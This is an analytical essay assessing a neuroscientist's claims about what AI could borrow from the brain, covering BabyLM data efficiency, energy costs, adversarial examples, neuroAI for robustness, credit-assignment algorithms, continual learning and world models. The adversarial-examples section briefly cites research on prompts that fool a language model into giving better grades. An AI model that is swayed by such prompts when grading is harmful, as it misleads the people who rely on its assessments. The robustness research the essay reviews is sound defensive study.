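But the right few bits can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. One line of code can tell a network to use the same filter everywhere in an image, which removes almost all the weights that a convolutional layer would otherwise have to learn. A genome could likewise encode a layout and learning rules that let a child learn much more from the same experience. For this reason, Zador, Fellous and colleagues want AI developers to replace random initial weights with structured starting points. Ganguli's reply shows that evolution did not store the finished brain in DNA, but inheritance could still contribute substantially to human data efficiency.

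### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from human-sized amounts of text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's new track for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

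The entrants do surprisingly well on grammar. Each item in the BLiMP test pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that some entrants scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The entrants scored below both that model and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and could not reliably learn a new task from a prompt. Earlier research suggests that the circuits for this ability form only after a network has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

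Most of the ten trillion words are therefore unnecessary for learning grammar. They seem to provide factual knowledge and flexibility in handling new tasks. Some of that knowledge is far beyond what any one person knows, so part of the data gap exists because a large model has to store much more.

The 2025 results give less support to some of the proposed remedies. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach, but the best-performing entrants changed the training objective or the network's design. Entrants in a new track could use a larger model to teach their own, but scores there were generally lower than in the main text-only track. The only entry trained on images as well as text did worse than the organisers' baselines, though the organisers suspect that their own rules held it back. In the main track, nobody beat the average score of a baseline built on the previous year's winning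 design. These results show that putting a fixed set of texts in a better order is not enough, but they don't rule out the kind of teaching Ganguli has in mind, in which adults choose lessons over many years and children choose their own experiments.

Results from 2026 point to the quality of the text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the multilingual track on 6 May was 80.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, later took the lead in that track with a system that scored 11 points above their baseline overall. They used a larger network that reads single characters, and they had a language model summarise and translate the training text. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so some of the benefit came from outside the quota. On the first challenge, Wilcox (2025) similarly concludes that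 human-sized text is enough for robust linguistic generalisation, but that the models do not yet achieve it by means a child could plausibly use.

Ganguli's work on data efficiency concerns which examples a network should learn from. When developers add random data, the error usually falls as a power law, $E=cN^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Ganguli told Weiler that this happens because a random new example mostly repeats what a large dataset already contains. His group selected examples that were not redundant and found, in theory and in some experiments, that the error could fall exponentially. Each further halving then takes the same number of extra examples instead of 1,024 times the previous total. Somebody must first collect a large pool of examples, which a child does not have,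 and work out which are worth keeping. Selection therefore reduces the work of training more than the work of collecting data.

### The price of a bit

In the essay for Stanford HAI, Ganguli compared the brain, which uses 20 watts, with supercomputers that draw megawatts, and attributed the difference to digital computing. A digital chip flips huge numbers of bits at every tick of its clock, very fast and almost without error. Under the laws of thermodynamics, this speed and reliability require energy. He argues that biology avoids much of this energy use because its intermediate steps can be slow and unreliable, as long as the final answer is good enough. In *Mind in the mirror*, a Stanford profile of Ganguli, Morrison writes that faster or more precise answers usually take more energy.

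The thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing one bit is $kT\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. The essay gives figures in femtojoules (fJ, or $10^{-15}$ joules) for the energy that one signal uses as it travels through the brain. The table compares them with the minimum.

| Stage | Distance | Speed | Time | Energy | Multiple of the minimum |
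|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, across the synapse | 20 nanometres | 1 mm/s | 20 microseconds | 2.3 fJ | 780,000 |
| Passive electrical, through the cell body | 10 micrometres | 1 m/s | 10 microseconds | 23 fJ | 7.8 million |
| Electrical spike, along the axon | 1 centimetre | 100 m/s | 100 microseconds | 6,000 fJ | 2 billion |

Ganguli concludes that the brain uses extra energy for speed only when it needs speed. The times fit this well, since the signal moves faster over longer distances and no stage takes more than a tenth of a millisecond. But the spike also travels 1,000 times as far as the passive signal for about 260 times the energy, so it uses the least energy per micrometre of the three. The figures therefore don't show how much of the spike's extra energy is due to speed rather than distance.

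The brain also uses far more energy than the thermodynamic limit requires, although that limit applies to erasing a bit, not sending one, so it is only a reference point here. Reliability also takes fairly little energy in principle. If an energy barrier $E$ protects a bit from random heat, the chance of an error is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$. An error rate of one in a thousand takes a barrier of about $7kT$, and one in a million billion takes about $35kT$, so making the bit a trillion times more reliable takes only about five times as much energy. Speed can require much more energy, but the need for reliable bits cannot by itself explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

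Zador, Fellous and colleagues offer a different main explanation for the energy gap. Ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. Synapses both store information and help to process it, so the brain largely avoids moving data this way. If they are right, engineers could close much of the gap with digital chips that place memory next to the processor, whereas they would need a new kind of device if the main problem were digital bits.

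### Power is not energy

In 2026, Ganguli compared the 20 watts a brain uses with the tens of megawatts used to train a language model, and described the gap as six orders of magnitude. These figures measure power, the rate of energy use. A fair comparison of learning also has to include time, because a training run lasts months and a human education lasts decades.

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. A hypothetical training run that draws 30 megawatts for 100 days would use 72,000 megawatt-hours, about 20,000 times as much. Zador, Fellous and colleagues put the energy for training a frontier model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, or 14,000 times the brain's total. Both comparisons give a gap of about four orders of magnitude.

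One trained model can also serve many people, whereas every human brain has to learn for itself. In the example above, the training energy per user falls below what a brain uses during a 20-year education once the model has about 20,000 users. With 100 million users, each person's share is 0.72 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 36 hours. Running the model takes additional energy. Ganguli recalled in the podcast that generating one image took about as much energy as charging a phone. If a full charge is 15 watt-hours, a brain uses that much in 45 minutes, and most illustrators need at least that long to make an image. The comparison leaves out the rest of the human body, which needs several times as much power as the brain. It also leaves out the failed experiments and chip manufacturing behind a successful training run.

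The total energy demand is still large. Ganguli mentions talk of building nuclear power plants to supply data centres that draw a gigawatt, enough to run 50 million brains.

Hardware that works more like a brain exists but has not displaced ordinary chips. Analog devices compute with continuous physical quantities. A digital chip adds numbers with a circuit of many transistors, while an analog circuit can let voltages or currents combine, as a neuron does. Neuromorphic chips are modeled on other features of the brain. For example, artificial neurons on Intel's Loihi 2 exchange brief spikes, and the hardware computes only when a spike arrives. This saves substantial energy when few neurons are active. Today's large models instead multiply huge tables of numbers at every step, which suits graphics processors much better.

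*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the 2025 workshop, describes analog chips as a technology that has matured since the engineer Carver Mead introduced it in 1986. Zador, Fellous and colleagues are more guarded about neuromorphic chips. They write that wider use depends on algorithms designed for spikes from the start, and they suggest that researchers borrow the efficient digital processors in smartphones instead of waiting for neuromorphic chips to reach production scale. Their goal is to have, in 10 to 20 years, a machine that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt.

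### Small changes that fool a network

Ganguli's main evidence on robustness comes from adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network. In a typical test on small colour photographs, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. People barely notice the changes, but an ordinary network that classifies almost 95% of the original photographs correctly can misclassify every altered one. Researchers discovered the problem more than a decade ago and have not solved it.

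Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The researchers looked at the set of all points that a network calls, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across, using

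$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

For real photographs of one kind of object, $d$ was about 10. For the images that the ordinary network assigned to the same category, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and nearly all the sampled images looked like noise to a person. With larger images, the network's set had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, matched equally vast sets of images to "a photo of a bedroom" and to a string of random letters.

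Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills almost the whole space, so every picture of a dog lies very close to something the network classifies as a cat. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional categories, and confirmed this across 18 networks. The most robust of them resisted attacks on about 71% of images, but even the best networks' categories had about 250 dimensions. A person could recognise a horse, dog or deer in samples from a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional categories, which had between 80 and 140 dimensions.

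The pattern doesn't prove that high dimension causes the weakness, since the training that makes a network robust might also reduce its dimensions. The researchers' simplified mathematical model offers a mechanism, but the effect it predicts is too small. As the dimension rises in the model, the expected squared distance from a random image to the category falls from about 500 to about 50, while an attacker limited to 8 steps can cover a squared distance of only about 3. Their measurements on real networks fit better, because there the distance falls almost to zero. The comparison also understates the human dimension. People recognise cats in drawings and through heavy visual noise, so the full set of images they would call a cat must have more dimensions than a collection of photographs. The true gap is probably smaller than 3,060 to 10, but it is real, since networks confidently classify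 some noise as a cat.

Language models have comparable weaknesses. Ganguli cites his work with Atsushi Yamamura on prompts that fool a language model into giving better grades. The two reports on the 2025 workshop differ in emphasis. Fellous and colleagues describe language models as fragile under small changes that would not trouble a person. Zador, Fellous and colleagues call the best models impressively robust within language and say the serious failures occur in driving, robotics and industrial monitoring.

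### Can brain data make AI safer?

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues argue for funding neuroscience partly because it could make AI more robust. An AI system that acts in the world will meet situations its developers did not foresee, and attackers will try to mislead it. The best defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. On small images, the most robust networks have needed about as much computing as GPT-3.5 and are still less robust than people. Human perception is already robust, so Mineault and colleagues propose recording how the brain's sensory areas respond, building networks that reproduce those responses, and transferring to AI systems whatever makes human perception robust.

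Early results were encouraging. One group built a front end for an image network to match properties of the macaque visual cortex, which raised the network's accuracy under strong attack by 37 percentage points. Another trained a network to match the responses of 8,000 neurons in mice and raised its accuracy on noisy images by 22.5 points. But most such studies compared their networks with ordinary ones that had no defences.

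Mineault and colleagues' own simulations raise the strongest doubt. They used a robust artificial network in place of the brain and trained a second network to imitate its internal activity. With the smallest training set, the imitator answered 62% of attacked examples correctly, compared with 45% for a network that learned only from labels. Adversarial training without imitation reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one point, though they estimate that an improvement of that size would otherwise take about twice the computing. In a second simulation with small photographs, noise in the recorded activity reduced and eventually removed the benefit, and real brain recordings are noisy.

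Mineault and colleagues conclude that neural data offer "a rather narrow direct path" to robustness, and place more hope in learning the principles behind robust perception. Even fully robust perception would solve only part of the safety problem, because a system that sees perfectly well can still pursue a harmful goal. They acknowledge that human brains perceive robustly but also produce prejudice and war. As far as they knew in 2024, nobody had run the most direct test of their idea, which would be to train a network purely to imitate brain recordings on a large scale and then attack it.

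## What the essay proposed to borrow from the brain

In his essay for Stanford HAI, Ganguli suggested that engineers borrow the brain's methods. This is a different use of neuroscience from training networks to imitate brain recordings.

### Credit assignment

Ganguli illustrates credit assignment with a tennis player who hits the ball badly. The player sees the mistake hundreds of milliseconds after the stroke, and the brain must then work out which synapses to change.

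Engineers solve this problem in artificial networks with backpropagation. The algorithm starts from the errors at the output and works backwards, giving each unit $j$ an error signal $\delta_j$, which measures how much the total error would change if the unit's input changed slightly:

$$\delta_j=\sigma'(a_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k, \qquad \Delta w_{ji}=-\eta\,\delta_j h_i$$

The sum runs over the units that $j$ feeds, with each one's error signal $\delta_k$ multiplied by the weight $w_{kj}$ of the connection to it. The factor $\sigma'(a_j)$ is how strongly unit $j$ responds to a small change in its total input $a_j$. The formula on the right changes the weight from an earlier unit $i$, using that unit's output $h_i$ and a small step size $\eta$. Suppose $j$ feeds two units through weights of 2 and −1, their error signals are 0.5 and 0.3, and the response factor is 1. Then $\delta_j$ is 2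 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3, or 0.7.

A real synapse from $i$ to $j$ could plausibly detect the activity of both neurons. It could not detect the 2 and the −1, which are the strengths of other synapses on the far side of neuron $j$, because synapses carry signals in only one direction. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) add, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, that backpropagation needs error signals that travel backwards without affecting the neurons' ordinary activity, and that known feedback in the brain doesn't work that way.

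Ganguli writes that the brain must use a local learning rule, in which each synapse uses only information physically available to it. He counts chemical signals that reflect errors as local information, so by his definition the formula on the right is also local, as long as something delivers $\delta_j$ to the neuron. Nobody knows how a useful error signal could reach the neuron.

One answer is feedback alignment, which replaces the weights $w_{kj}$ in the sum with fixed random numbers. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) showed in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* that networks can still learn this way, because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. Suppose a chain of three units should copy its input, both forward weights start at zero, and the random feedback weight is −1. An input of 1 produces an output of 0, which is too low, but the feedback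 pushes the hidden unit down, so the first weight becomes negative. The hidden unit now goes down when the input goes up, so the output weight must also become negative to raise the output. The product of the two negative weights is positive, so the chain learns to copy its input. Because the output weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, the feedback pushes the hidden unit in the right direction.

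In larger networks, the feedback helps if it points within 90 degrees of the direction that backpropagation would choose. In Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments, the angle began at about 90 degrees and soon shrank. Feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of handwritten digits, and backpropagation 2.4%. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) then simplified the method by sending the output error straight to every layer. The simplified method nearly matched backpropagation on small photographs with fully connected networks.

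Feedback alignment did badly on a harder test five months before Ganguli's essay, when Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap, tried it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 6.9% correctly, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in a network of the same design. They cautioned that better tuning might help. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) soon reported that feedback weights with the right signs but the wrong sizes gave results close to backpropagation's. That leaves less information to transport, but the feedback connections must still get the right signs somehow.

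Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that fixed random feedback fails almost completely in a small vision transformer. They used learned feedback instead. A small helper network for each part of the main network learns to predict the final answer from that part's activity, and the helper's sensitivity to each unit replaces the random numbers.

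| Task | Feedback | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2014 | Fixed and random | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, 2018 | Fixed and random | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet with a transformer, 2026 | Fixed and random, sent directly | 0.7% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet with a transformer, 2026 | Learned | 66.3% | 73.6% |

Lin and colleagues achieved the impressive 66.3% by dividing the transformer into three parts and using ordinary backpropagation inside each, so the result doesn't come from a local rule. When they divided another network into 16 parts, so that feedback went to individual layers, its accuracy on a 100-category test was 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation.

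Language models show the same pattern. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to two billion weights by dividing their 24 layers into two or four blocks. Each block predicts the next word and learns only from its own error. The largest model averaged 45.8% on six language tests with two blocks and 45.3% with four, compared with 46.1% when trained by backpropagation through the whole model. Blocks don't have to wait for one another, which saves memory, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best comparable setup with backpropagation. But each block still contains 6 to 12 layers that learn by backpropagation.

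Ganguli had predicted roughly this benefit. He expected local rules to allow highly parallel learning without the communication that backpropagation requires, although he had brain-like chips in mind and Yin and colleagues used ordinary graphics processors. Random feedback also suits some unusual hardware. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used it to train a language transformer with an optical device that does the random multiplication by scattering light.

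Ganguli was less convincing when he called credit assignment an unsolved problem "plaguing both neuroscience and AI". Neuroscientists lack a working answer, but AI has backpropagation, which already assigns credit very well in artificial networks, even if engineers would like it to be more efficient.

Their best recent evidence comes from Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Researchers can't usually tell whether a neuron is receiving the right error signal, because they don't know how that neuron affects the animal's behaviour. Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding themselves what effect the neurons would have. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and used the difference in activity between the groups to rotate a striped pattern on a screen.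 The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so activity in one group reduced the error and activity in the other increased it.

The team compared each neuron's cell body with its distant dendrites, which receive feedback from elsewhere in the brain. When the error was falling, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity in their cell bodies, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. The pattern reversed when the error was rising. These differences appeared in all six mice, whereas a single signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups alike. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice no longer learned normally.

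Neuroscientists had doubted that brains could send such precise signals to individual neurons, according to MIT, where the team worked. The experiment is strong evidence that they can, but not that the brain uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the dendritic activity may reflect the task rather than instruct synapses to change. The chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly, so the experiment does not show how an error signal would travel through many layers.

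Theorists have offered several possible mechanisms. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, modelled a cortex in which dedicated error neurons carry out backpropagation. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, addressed the delay in the tennis example. In their model, error information spreads through the network like a diffusing chemical and reaches neurons that get no direct feedback. Such models show what a brain could do. Gershman's warning that neuroscientists tend to find the algorithms engineers have given them applies here. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) says it is still disputed whether backpropagation is a plausible model of biological learning.

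### Complex synapses

A synapse in an artificial network is a single number, while one in the hippocampus, which stores recent memories, contains hundreds of kinds of interacting molecules. Ganguli argues that this machinery may be essential to memory.

Suppose each synapse can only be weak or strong, and each new memory resets a random fraction $q$ of them. A memory's trace starts at size $q$ and shrinks to $q(1-q)^n$ after $n$ more memories. If $q$ is 10%, the trace falls from 10% to 0.05% after 50 more memories. If $q$ is 1%, the trace is still 0.6% after 50 memories, but it was only 1% to begin with and may be too faint to recall. Lowering $q$ therefore slows forgetting but also makes each new memory fainter. In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed that a synapse escapes this trade-off by having several internal states, some easy to change and some hard. It can then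 learn quickly at first and gradually become more resistant to change.

Artificial networks forget for a different reason. Their weights can take a huge number of values, but training on a new task changes each weight to suit that task without protecting the values the old task relied on, which causes catastrophic forgetting.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, addressed this by giving each weight a record of its own usefulness. During training, the computer tracks how much of the fall in error came from changes in weight $k$, a quantity called $\omega_k$. At the end of the task it calculates an importance,

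$$\Omega_k=\sum_{\text{old tasks}}\frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is how far the weight moved during that task and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A weight is important if a small movement reduced the error a lot. On the next task, the network minimises

$$\tilde L=L_{\text{new}}+c\sum_k\Omega_k(\tilde\theta_k-\theta_k)^2,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weight's current value, $\tilde\theta_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $c$ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge.

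Suppose the old task left a weight at 1, the new task's error is $(w+1)^2$, so it wants −1, and $c$ is 1. The best compromise is

$$w=\frac{\Omega-1}{\Omega+1}.$$

With an importance of 10, the weight settles at 0.82, close to the value that works for the old task. With an importance of 0.1, it settles at −0.82. A large network can learn several tasks this way because many of its weights matter little to any one task.

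Zenke and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in turn, each requiring a network to tell two handwritten digits apart. By the end, an ordinary network's accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to chance, while the protected network had lost little accuracy. In another test, they trained a network on ten versions of the digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The protected network did only slightly worse than one trained on all ten at once.

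These tests were fairly easy. The researchers told the network when one task ended and the next began, and in the five-task test each task had its own output units. Elastic weight consolidation, a similar method that measures importance only at the end of each task, did about as well on the shuffled digits. The method also gets its gradients from backpropagation, so it doesn't help with credit assignment.

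Neither method became a general solution. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) concludes that no method of this family has comprehensively solved continual learning. A 2025 survey by Shankar, Pan and colleagues, which began as a university course project, still lists lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting as an open challenge.

Published training methods for large language models generally avoid the problem of forgetting instead. Developers mix all the subjects together during pretraining, so there is no old task to forget, and usually freeze the weights before release. They supply new information in the prompt or through a search tool. When developers train a model to follow human preferences after pretraining, they commonly use a relative of the 2017 penalty to keep its output from moving too far from the original model's. This protects the model's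 behaviour as a whole, without assigning an importance to each weight.

Ganguli thought that AI was probably "leaving major performance gains on the table" by ignoring synaptic complexity. That remains possible, but he overstated the difference between biological and artificial synapses, even for 2018. Adam, the popular training algorithm that Zenke and colleagues used, already stored two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Artificial synapses therefore had a hidden state during training, although engineers designed it to speed up learning rather than to preserve memories.

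### Modularity and starting from scratch

Different parts of the brain do different jobs. The hippocampus supports memory for events, the basal ganglia help to choose actions, and the cerebellum makes practised movements automatic. Movement depends on nested loops, in which the spinal cord corrects errors within 20 milliseconds, the motor cortex makes more sophisticated corrections within about 50, and vision guides slower, conscious ones. Mammals separated by 100 million years of evolution share much of this organisation, which Ganguli takes as a sign that it is useful.

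He concluded from this that tabula rasa training is "likely an infeasible path" to more general human-like intelligence, which was the essay's boldest forecast. The evidence for it was weak. Evolution may preserve a structure because it works well, or because changing it would break too much else. The essay also describes the neocortex as many similar columns that may all perform variations on one computation, which seems closer to a uniform network than a modular one.

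Large language models soon provided a test of the forecast. Those with published designs start from random weights and stack dozens of nearly identical transformer blocks. Many newer ones send each word through only a few of their many "expert" subnetworks, but engineers don't assign these subnetworks jobs in advance, the way evolution specialised the cerebellum. OpenAI doesn't publish the full designs of its best models, so outsiders can't rule out that they contain more specialised parts.

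These models now do mathematics that experts had failed to do. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

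Mathematics has unusually clear standards of success, and the models do less well at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. These are limits on their generality, but nothing in the results suggests that brain-like modules would remove them.

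Just before the forecast, Ganguli writes that starting from random weights may be "too hard of a problem to solve for more complex tasks". That is a claim about what such networks can do, and on that reading the forecast was wrong. A defender of the essay could reply that "human-like" meant learning as people do, from little data and through experience, which large models certainly don't do.

Ganguli is more cautious in his *Daedalus* article, where he calls training a "single homogeneous monolithic architecture like the transformer" data inefficient but no longer calls the uniform approach infeasible. He suggests that the brain learns from less data because its regions have different learning rules and exchange limited amounts of information. This argument fits the evidence much better because the data gap is real, but nobody has shown that modules of this kind account for much of the gap.

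His claim that the kind of generalization behind the leap from Newton to Einstein "remains uniquely human" has held up less well. Ganguli (2024) had similarly argued in *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* that AI "doesn't yet do the deep logical reasoning that we can do". The *Daedalus* article appeared in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue, before the proof of local smoothing, which specialists had failed to find for 35 years and which is hard to explain as a repetition of training data.

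Ganguli also describes how a machine can go beyond its data. A language model generates the next step of a proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again, possibly learning from each success. This works where a computer can check the answer. Einstein had to decide which questions to ask and which concepts to give up, and proving an existing conjecture doesn't test the ability to make those decisions. The narrower claim that only people have invented a theory as new as general relativity still stands, though very few people have done so.

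### World models and curiosity

As his last example of what machines lack, Ganguli describes a baby who sees one object pass through a wall and another hang in the air. Given both to play with, the baby pushes the first against solid surfaces and drops the second. Ganguli concludes that babies have a model of the physical world, notice when something violates it and run experiments to find out more.

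Ganguli cites only a 2001 book on infant learning, but his description closely matches Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson's 2015 study, *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, which tested 110 infants aged 11 months. Some infants saw an object seem to do something impossible, such as a ball rolling through a wall or a toy car staying up without support. Others saw nearly identical but possible events. Infants who had seen an impossible event learned new facts about the object better and explored it more. They also tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float.

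The study differs from Ganguli's version mainly in that it compared groups of infants who had seen different events, rather than giving one baby both magical objects. The result still supports his view that infants explore in a way that suits what surprised them. It doesn't show that their expectations are innate, because an 11-month-old has spent most of a year watching objects fall and collide.

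Ganguli proposed to give machines a similar drive, and cited *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018). Its agent moves around a simulated room containing objects and receives no external reward. One network, the world model, predicts what will happen after each action. A second network predicts how wrong the world model will be, and the agent chooses actions with large predicted errors. As the world model learns to predict one kind of event, those errors shrink and the agent moves on to something else. The agent learned to predict the effects of its own movement, then began to pay attention to objects and gather them. What it learned also helped it to recognise and locate objects. HAI's "Learning to Play" grant continued this line of research.

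An agent whose curiosity drives it to seek prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise, which it will never learn to predict. It would be better to reward the agent for improving its predictions, but improvement is harder to measure than error.

World models have since improved a great deal. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent largely on futures that its own world model predicted, much as Ganguli had suggested. The agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations, a task that takes a long series of steps. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. They used the resulting model to plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and move objects.

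Researchers have also given networks the infants' test. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos made larger errors on impossible events than on possible ones. Even a week's worth of training video was enough to do better than chance. The network succeeded without built-in knowledge of objects, which is further evidence against the essay's pessimism about starting from scratch. But in *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used more complex scenes and found that most of the models they tested did no better than chance, while people were almost always right. Those scores date from mid-2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

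Ganguli was right that world models would become important, but much of the progress has come from passive learning on huge video collections. The infants in Stahl and Feigenson's study, by contrast, chose what to investigate. Curiosity has contributed much less to these systems than scale has. Zador, Fellous and colleagues noted that physical skill also remains a weakness.
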